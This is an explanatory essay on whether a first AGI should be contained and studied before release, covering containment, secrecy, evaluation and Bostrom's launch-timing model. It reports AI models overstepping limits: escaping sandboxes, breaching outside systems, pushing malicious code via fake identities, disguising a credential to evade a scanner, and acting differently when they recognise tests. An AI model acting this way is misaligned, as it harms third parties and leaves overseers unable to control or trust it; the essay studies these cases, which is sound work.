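# Should a first artificial general intelligence be contained and studied before release, and what are the limits of secret research?

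## What does it mean to contain a first AGI and study it before release?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as good as skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, from writing software to running a company. Several companies are trying to build one. The first to succeed will have to choose whether to release the system or keep it isolated and study it until its developers understand how it works and what it is likely to do. This choice was hypothetical for a long time, but it is now a practical matter because the leading companies have working systems stronger than anything they sell.

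### Why AGI has no agreed test

Definitions of AGI differ widely. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) quotes two of them. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, asks only for a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, uses a much stricter definition in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He requires a system to be at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, skill and job. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still fall well short of Kokotajlo's.

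The term "artificial general intelligence" was loosely defined from the start. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, the physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a piece on automated weaponry that hardly anyone noticed, and Legg came up with it again a few years later when a group of researchers needed a book title. The article lists four current definitions that are incompatible. OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, the researcher François Chollet by how efficiently a system learns, DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic by how much a system speeds up research.

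The disagreement became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and concludes that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

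Astra's test scores do not establish whether it is an AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, it scored 62.7% through the testers' standard software and 99.9% through an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. 虎嗅网 reports that the length of task Astra can handle alone drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

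Some of the dispute is about what "general" requires. Musser interviewed several researchers for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in Scientific American. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman only at arithmetic. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks AGI has not come yet, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

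There is unlikely to be a day when everyone agrees that the first AGI exists, so a rule that takes effect "at AGI" has no clear trigger. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to contain such a trigger, but the companies have replaced it with a fixed term, and Brockman now describes AGI as more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. In practice, people who ask whether to hold back the first AGI are asking about the strongest unreleased system. In September 2026, that was plausibly an internal OpenAI model that the company said was more capable than Astra. It had just produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

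### How developers make a system, and where they can stop

A developer begins by training a neural network, which means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Pretraining adjusts them so that the network predicts text well, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them so that it does well on tasks that people or software score. For most purposes the weights are the system, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. The developer tests the model during and after training. Its staff then start working with the model, and finally the company offers it to customers.

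OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a version of this sequence with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment means a company's use of a system it built, whether or not anyone outside has access. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and the safeguards around it, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

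A developer can stop at four points, and companies used all of them in 2026.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the delay was to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

Containment can include pausing training. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* attributes this to a security incident in July and to signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

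Before employees may use a newly trained model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and how easily its overseers can monitor it. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which Amodei presents as an experiment, before it uses each new frontier model in research on building better ones.

Most people think of containment as a hold before release. Many developers tie this hold to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the rules for a system change. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model still in development reaches "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

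To contain and study a first AGI, a developer has to stop after a working system exists. Stopping before or during training gives more time but leaves no finished system to examine. A withheld system is one that its developer has finished but chosen not to make generally available.

A company can also release a system to different degrees. It can give access to successively wider groups, deciding at each step whether to continue (staged release), or open the system to the public or any paying customer at once (general release). In either case it can keep the weights on its own machines, watch how people use the model, and withdraw it. If it publishes the weights, it loses those options. Anyone who downloads them can also remove the safeguards with further training. Doing this to Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees, according to AI Frontiers.

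Outsiders usually learn of a new capability late in this sequence. Kokotajlo's informed guess is that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists.

### Containment and secrecy

Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, for instance by cutting it off from the internet. Older texts call this "boxing". OpenAI now uses several layers of containment: software that restricts what the model can access, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computers, and a boundary between the whole cluster and the internet.

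The main worry behind containment is misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims or breaks limits in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines it more broadly, as any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Kokotajlo's loose taxonomy gives a better idea of what a researcher would look for. A system may have picked up the wrong goals in training, or the right goals in a brittle form that fails when circumstances change. Its concepts may differ subtly from its developers', or its goals may be just what they asked for but have disastrous side effects that nobody foresaw. Kokotajlo also includes systems that faithfully carry out the wishes of reckless or selfish creators, but these fall outside the definition used here because the developers got what they intended.

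Some misaligned systems would try to stop their developers from noticing and fixing the fault. AI Futures Project treats this as the dangerous case because one such failure in a very capable and trusted system could be catastrophic.

Secrecy is separate from containment. It means limiting who outside a project knows that a system exists, what it can do or how it behaves. A developer can contain a system and publish all its findings, or keep a system's existence secret while employees use it on the open internet.

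| | Outsiders know of the system | Outsiders do not know of it |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | The unreleased OpenAI model that produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | Any new model still in isolation and not yet announced; no outsider can name a current one |
| Not contained | GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026 | The OpenAI research model that got out of its isolation in July 2026, until staff noticed |

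The Navier–Stokes model belongs in the first cell, with a small reservation. OpenAI cites that work, which used 10,000 copies of an AI agent, as an example of its research stage, where the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The public knows that the model exists and one remarkable thing it did, but that is much less than knowing how it behaves, so "known" is a matter of degree.

The July case is the least comfortable of the four because OpenAI did not at first realise that its models had escaped containment. The company was testing how well they could attack computer systems, with some safeguards turned down. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.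 The model mainly responsible was a research system that OpenAI had no plans to release. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal service the models were misusing became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and that OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day.

An unannounced model in ordinary internal deployment is also unreleased but not contained, even without a breach. At this stage OpenAI's models can reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure, and OpenAI describes the step as a large change in risk. Whether a model has been released is therefore a poor guide to whether it is contained. A company can truthfully say that it is holding a model back from the public while that model has wide access to the company's own systems.

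Separating containment from secrecy also makes it easier to see which one an argument supports. If a system might break into other people's computers, that is a reason to contain it but not to hide its existence. The concern that rivals would race harder if they heard of a breakthrough is a reason for secrecy, but it has no bearing on whether the system should have an internet connection.

### The main positions

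Some people think nobody should build AGI until control is assured. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. According to a version of the argument published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, an AGI would almost inevitably spread beyond its makers' control by being deliberately released, being stolen or copying its own weights, so nobody should develop one without a cooperative international effort that can keep it under control.

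Others would build the system, then contain and study it before release. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, a 2014 forum post, predicts that a large crash programme will produce the first AGI before anyone can guarantee its safety. It proposes containing that early, fairly weak system and experimenting on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also takes this approach and models how long the pause before release should last.

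OpenAI's stated policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release systems in stages and learn from their use. In a safety statement that Fortune (2025) covered in March, the company describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in the world. But OpenAI says it may confine future models to secure settings or trusted users if the risks become unacceptable.

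Kokotajlo would keep the weights out of dangerous hands but tell the public what the latest systems can do. He also wants outside scientists to study the systems and criticise the developer's safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

These positions address somewhat different questions, and a person can hold more than one. A supporter of the 2014 proposal, which is about containment, can also agree with Kokotajlo about secrecy. OpenAI contains its models during research and then releases them in stages. Kokotajlo's own organisation has also changed its position since the essay on secrecy: in December 2026, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

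## What can be learned from a contained system, and what only from one in use?

The case for containing a first AGI depends on how much researchers can learn about it in isolation. Delaying release to study the system improves safety if the research shows how it will behave once people use it, but helps much less if the important faults appear only in use.

### The 2014 proposal

*How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* predicts that AGI would come from a large state-backed programme like the Manhattan Project, because nobody builds this kind of technology by accident in a basement. Hype and foreign competition would create the political will for the programme and hurry it along, so it would finish before anyone could prove the system safe. Its builders would then fall back on ordinary computer security.

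This premise has held up well, except that private companies have led the work instead of governments. Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, and the sandboxes and network barriers that OpenAI relies on are ordinary computer security. One commenter warned that military enemies and commercial competitors would push developers to hurry, leaving little time for sandboxes. Another replied that the Americans put a fairly high value on safety during the space race, even though it was also rushed.

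The post then predicts that the first AGI will be weak, "a Chicago Pile, not a Trinity". Chicago Pile-1 was the first nuclear reactor, a breakthrough that put nobody in immediate danger, while Trinity was the first nuclear bomb test. The prediction assumes that prototypes are slow, fragile and poor compared with what the same technology later achieves. In particular, the argument depends on the first system being too weak to improve itself explosively or to break the security around it.

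This was true of the early language models, but not of the current systems that some people call AGI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that needed about an hour to find a hole in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up. A commenter in 2014 raised a more basic objection, that the only feasible route to AGI might be a system that improves itself, and that such a system could pass through the weak stage too quickly for anyone to study it. That has not happened so far.

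A period of several years follows, in which researchers can study a series of weak AGIs. This assumes that developers control the pace by limiting each system's hardware, data and access to its own code. Researchers have had something like this period, since they have been experimenting on general-purpose language models for most of a decade. But companies sold those models to the public instead of keeping them in a laboratory, and built the next ones increasingly with the models' help.

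The last step is that experiments teach what theory could not. The post suggests using honeypots, or planted opportunities to misbehave, and testing how well people can monitor a system's thoughts and whether its constraints survive when it modifies itself. The discussion under the post adds that the version being studied need never leave containment, and that only a successor, substantially changed in light of the experiments, would be a candidate for release.

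All of this assumes that how a system behaves in containment indicates how it, or its successor, will behave after release. This is the weakest of the four premises, and most of the evidence from 2026 bears on it.

### Why a running system might be necessary

The 2014 post treats the lack of a safety theory as bad luck. A year later, *Safe Baby AGI*, by Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, argued that it was unavoidable. An AGI must adapt because it has to cope with environments its designers did not foresee, and an adaptive system's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design. It will also make mistakes, because its time, hardware and knowledge are limited. The paper concludes that nobody can predict an AGI's behaviour over the medium or long term, even with the full source code, and that any proposal about its safety is weak conjecture until there is a running system to examine.

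They therefore wanted developers to build the system and raise it carefully in the laboratory, letting it develop only as far as they were comfortable with. They thought this was safe because an AGI would start as a "baby", too inexperienced to charm its keepers or hide its intelligence, and the keepers would notice if it began to gather resources or learn harmful skills. Even in the most alarming forecasts, they argued, a system did not go from harmless to world-threatening in one step, so there would be a chance to intervene.

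The idea that a first AGI would start out like a baby has held up badly. Bieger and colleagues named learning to read as one of the events that would let a system acquire vast knowledge, and thought that developers must prevent such events to avoid a runaway. Modern models start by learning from text, in pretraining. By the time anyone can begin to educate one, it has already absorbed a large share of what people have written, including material about hacking and deceit.

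The argument about prediction has lasted better, but it also counts against trusting contained experiments. It was meant to show that theory is not enough without experiment. Yet if behaviour depends on surroundings as much as on design, a laboratory is only one more set of surroundings, and good conduct there guarantees little about conduct elsewhere.

### What "understood" could mean

Developers who plan to study a system until they understand its design need some idea of when they would be finished. "Understood" could mean at least three things, some far harder to achieve than others.

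The least demanding is that developers can predict how the system will behave on tests. This works tolerably well for capabilities but not yet for misalignment, where UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the tests "still nascent". The institute considers it a much harder scientific problem to show whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance than to show what it can do. In 2026, OpenAI staff began using a new long-running model and saw unwanted behaviour that none of the company's existing evaluations had caught.

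A stronger sense is that people can read the system's inner workings. The easiest part to read is the chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works on a problem. It is useful, but a model can leave things out of it or give bad reasons for what it is doing. Researchers can also look inside the network with simple statistical tools. These can sometimes recover a particular fact from its internal activity, such as whether it registers a prompt as a test, but that falls far short of explaining what the whole network is aiming at.

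The most demanding sense is that developers can derive how the system will behave in situations it has never met. Engineers can do this for a bridge, but nobody can do it for a frontier model, and if Bieger and colleagues are right, nobody will ever be able to do it completely. Limited guarantees may still be possible. One commenter on the 2014 post pointed out that a nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because it lacks the necessary parts, and suggested making AI safe in the same way, by leaving things out. But a guarantee that a system cannot do certain things doesn't help predict what a system with wide abilities will choose to do, which a developer needs to know before releasing one.

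When a developer in 2026 says it understands a model, it means in practice that it has tested the model extensively and read a lot of its reasoning. Even that understanding may not carry over to the next model. OpenAI treats what it has learned from older models, or from models trained in other ways, as helpful evidence about new ones but not as conclusive.

### Systems that recognise a test

Tests can mislead because a system may behave differently when it recognises one. Commenters raised this problem in 2014. One imagined a sandboxed AI that wants only to make paperclips but knows something about what its keepers hope to see, so its outputs would look friendly until they let it out.

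Others replied that this required a superintelligent deceiver, which an early system would not be. The first commenter had a good answer, which was that selection can produce the same result without a plan. If the keepers go on running the programs that look promising and shut down the others, a program can survive by trying things at random and repeating whatever works. Training a model on test results is selection of this kind.

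The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a study by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the testing organisation Apollo Research. The study found that models as old as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell tests from real use nearly as well as people could, though they tended to suspect a test too often. OpenAI accepts that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

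### The British test of July 2026

The best evidence on this comes from a July 2026 test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see what they could do at their best. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of the 43 runs it took part in.

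In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute had provided the internet connection, so Mythos 5 had not escaped. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the institute says it was not clear with earlier models that such an instruction was necessary. In some runs a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but the model misbehaved in others where it had everything it needed.

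Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they had been invented for the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's follow-up study published in October, tested this by replaying the scenario.

When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle at once, the software routinely has the model write a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue for up to 50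 turns, while a simulator generated the outside world's responses, or stopped the model and questioned it. They ran 225 continuations for each model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

With about four of the clarifications in place, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. Adding a section that told it outright not to attack reduced this to 3 runs out of 25. The researchers note that such an order would normally come in the instructions and not in a summary, so this may understate how well a plain prohibition works.

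This is hard to explain as honest confusion. The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. It often took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue its task, that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, though they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check.

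Other models had the same fault to a lesser degree. Of the seven in the main comparison, all but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap.

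Interviewing a contained system may therefore be a poor way for a developer to understand it. The models' answers were often right but did not predict how the models behaved. Reading the chain of thought helped more, and the researchers say they could not have understood the incident without it. But explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model.

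Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to test whether the incident was a fluke. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its chain of thought.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
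| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two models at the bottom have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical obstacles, so it might do worse where an attack was easier. A developer who looked only at behaviour would miss this difference.

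Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2% of its runs, and correctly identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. A model that suspects an alignment test generally does not attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on which explanation is right.

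This complicates the 2014 plan to experiment on one version and release only an improved successor. Mythos 5.1 is more or less that successor, and a drop from 60% to 0.3% is the kind of result that would persuade a developer to release it. But this evidence does not show how much of the drop would persist after release.

A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake, which pushes the results the other way, because a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high as an estimate of its conduct in the world. The researchers still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously when a model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this when it is false. OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76% of the traffic from its internal deployment.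 In separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers mistakenly told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

Making a test realistic can conflict with keeping it contained, and better test design can ease that conflict but probably not remove it. Researchers can learn more about the world from a test that resembles it more closely, and the simplest way to make a test realistic is to give the system some access to the outside world. The institute had left the internet on partly to match the conditions of a real attacker, which is how a stranger's software project became involved. It now requires a positive reason for granting internet access. The replays were fully isolated and very informative, but the researchers knew what to replay because of something that had happened outside.

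### Learning from use

OpenAI's iterative deployment reflects the rival view, that developers should expect to learn most from systems in use. OpenAI holds this view because it expects AGI to arrive gradually. If AGI came as a sudden jump, people could only practise for that moment and treat present systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. With gradual progress, developers learn from each release how people misuse a system, and society gets time to adapt.

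The best recent example is the long-running OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. A limited number of staff were using it under monitoring. In one case its instructions were to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but it got round its sandbox and published them on a public website, as the rules of the benchmark it was working on required. In another it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's safeguards had checked one action at a time, and some of these incidents consisted of steps that each looked acceptable.

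OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt it. In replays of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. By 20 July 2026, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks without seriously circumventing the safeguards.

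This is good evidence that using a system reveals faults that earlier testing misses. It is weaker evidence for general release, because the users were OpenAI's own staff, under monitoring, and the company could switch the model off. More users would presumably find more faults, but a developer could accept all of these findings and still refuse to sell the system.

The argument about adaptation does depend on outsiders. The institute credits human vigilance more than any technical barrier with preventing harm in the British incident. The maintainer was suspicious of the code, and so was a member of the public, who opened it only in a secure environment. People acquire habits like these by living with the technology, and it is hard to see how they would acquire them for a kind of system they had never encountered.

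The main reply is that learning from mistakes works only when the mistakes are survivable. In the 2014 discussion, one commenter listed fire, electricity, cars and nuclear power as dangers people had tamed through careful experiment. Another answered that humanity can survive a single car crash. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argues that scientific uncertainty about superintelligence is no reason to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone. It adds that continuous progress need not be slow. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s. Even if change on that scale were predictable, it could leave little time to learn from errors.

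OpenAI accepts that there is a limit. In an earlier statement on planning for AGI, it wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans. OpenAI and its critics disagree about who has to show that the limit is near. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained in 2025 that the company's newer position favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. MIRI's reply would put the burden on the developer to show that the system will not cause a catastrophe.

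Small mistakes can be irreversible too. When OpenAI's model published its results against instructions, the company quickly closed the posting, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method, and at least six later record entries cite it. Nobody was hurt, and the method was good. But closing the posting would have been just as ineffective if it had revealed a dangerous capability instead of a training trick.

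Much therefore depends on whether there is a stage at which a system is capable enough for its developers to learn something about AGI from it, but not yet capable enough to cause a disaster. OpenAI's approach assumes that this stage exists and that the company will notice when it is ending. MIRI objects that nobody knows where the two thresholds lie or how far apart they are. The 2014 proposal also depends on such a stage, but less heavily, because containment, if it works, keeps the effects of a mistake inside.

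## How long should a finished system be held back?

If a finished system could cure diseases as well as its developers hope, people it might have saved will die while the developers study it in isolation. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs those deaths against the danger of launching too early and calculates how long a developer should wait.

Under most of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best delay is between zero and a few years. Under some of them, launching the system immediately raises life expectancy even though it would probably kill everyone. His answer surprised many readers because he has spent decades warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

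Bostrom compares the decision to heart surgery. A patient may die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it, so a dangerous operation can be worth having. It can also be worth postponing if a better surgeon is on the way. He thinks the more common comparison, with Russian roulette, is misleading because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day from causes other than AI.

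The calculation counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. He also treats the launch as a single event, although he accepts that a real one would probably happen in many steps.

### Launch now or never

The simplest version has only two options, launching immediately and never launching. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without the new AI and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate. Launching then raises the quality-adjusted life expectancy of people now alive if the risk that it kills everyone is below

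1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

Bostrom puts average remaining life at 40 years, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so m₀ is 1/40. For life after a successful launch, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

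Making each year of life twice as good would raise the limit only slightly, to 98.6%. The length of life matters more. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is only the level of risk at which average life expectancy stops rising. In the forum discussion of the paper, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to read it as an acceptable risk. A 3% chance of 1,400 years of life averages 42 years, more than a certain 40, but hardly anyone would take that bet. Bostrom similarly says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

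### When waiting pays

A developer can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate s per year, so that after t years it is p₀·e^(−st). The expected remaining life of someone alive today is then

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀·e^(−st))/m₁

The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. This total is highest if the developer waits until the risk has fallen to

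(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

and then launches. If the risk is already below that level, waiting only costs lives.

Here is a worked example. The arithmetic is new, but the formula and the two death rates are Bostrom's. The risk starts at 20%.

| Rate s | Fall in risk over one year | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 32% (already below it) | None |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 2.9 years |
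| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 9 months |

In the slow case, a year of safety work lowers the risk by about one percentage point, from 20% to 19%. Over the same year 2.5% of people die, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch. These deaths lower the average person's chance of survival by about two percentage points, while the safety work raises it by about one, so waiting is worse than launching immediately.

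In the fast case, waiting is well worth it at first, but not for long. After nine months the remaining risk is so small that further work can hardly reduce it, while people are still dying at the usual rate. Moderate progress therefore justifies the longest waits. If the risk starts at 20%, the longest justified wait is about 3.3 years, when the risk falls by roughly a quarter each year.

In the middle row, a person has an 80% chance of surviving into the long life that follows an immediate launch. If the developer waits 2.9 years, about 7% of people die in the meantime, but the launch becomes safe enough to raise the overall chance to about 89%.

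Once the prize is large, making it larger barely changes the length of this wait. Raising it from 1,400 years to a million shortens the 2.9-year wait by less than a month. Several forum commenters complained that the 1,400 figure was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed, but the wait depends much more on how fast people are dying now and how fast the risk is falling.

People of different ages should therefore want different dates. With s at 0.5, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a wait of about four and a half months, and someone who expects another 60 should want 3.7 years. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay. He rejects the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from further years, which would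 favour the young and a later launch. He argues that extra years seem worth little in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove.

### How far the answer depends on values

Bostrom adds three refinements. He first discounts future life by 3% a year, for people who care less about the distant future. He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. Lastly, he allows for diminishing returns, so that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. The table gives the best wait in four cases as he adds each refinement to the ones before.

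| Assumptions | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 8 months | 13.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount | 29.1 years | 2.6 years | 15.8 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good | None | None | 11.1 years | 3.2 years |
| Diminishing returns | 4.4 years | 1.1 years | 12.5 years | 3.6 years |

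The right-hand column barely changes. If safety work halves the risk every year, people with quite different values can agree on a wait of three or four years. The left-hand column swings between an immediate launch and a delay of 29 years, so anyone who expects slow progress gets very little guidance from the model. (The individual numbers also need some care. One commenter recomputed the basic table and found that a wait of 14.3 years, for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, should be about 31.4. The formula bears this out.)

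### The pause after AGI exists

So far we have assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and splits the wait into the time until AGI is technically ready to deploy and a deliberate pause after that. Only the pause involves holding back a finished system. He also thinks the pause is easier to control than the time before it, which depends largely on technical difficulty and competition.

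Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Afterwards they can examine the real thing, run it under restrictions and use its own abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point. He also expects it to run out, because researchers will solve the easier problems first. His model has four stages:

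- **The first 0.3 years.** Researchers try out interventions that were impossible without the system, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year.
- **The following year.** The most obvious work is done, but advanced AI tools still help, and the risk falls by 25%.
- **The next five years.** Progress drops back to about its old pace, 5% or 10% a year depending on the scenario.
- **From then on.** Only fundamental research or a new kind of system brings further gains, at 2% a year.

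Compounded, these rates remove about 30% of the risk in the first stage and almost half by the end of the second. The next five years, at the lower rate, bring the total to only 60%. The case for pausing briefly just after AGI arrives is that most of the benefit comes in the first 16 months.

The next table gives the best pause length in four of Bostrom's eight scenarios, all using the 5% rate for the third stage. The percentages along the top are the risk of launching AGI today, if that were possible. In scenarios where AGI is still years away, safety work has already reduced that risk by the time the pause begins.

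| When AGI arrives | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

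Many of the recommended pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when the first, second and third stages end. The best policy is usually to wait until progress slows down, so the pause lasts about as long as Bostrom assumed fast progress would last. He chose the stage lengths for illustration, and nobody has measured them. If fast progress lasted three years instead of 16 months, many of these pauses would presumably grow to match. The general advice to pause while progress is fast is better supported than any particular number of months.

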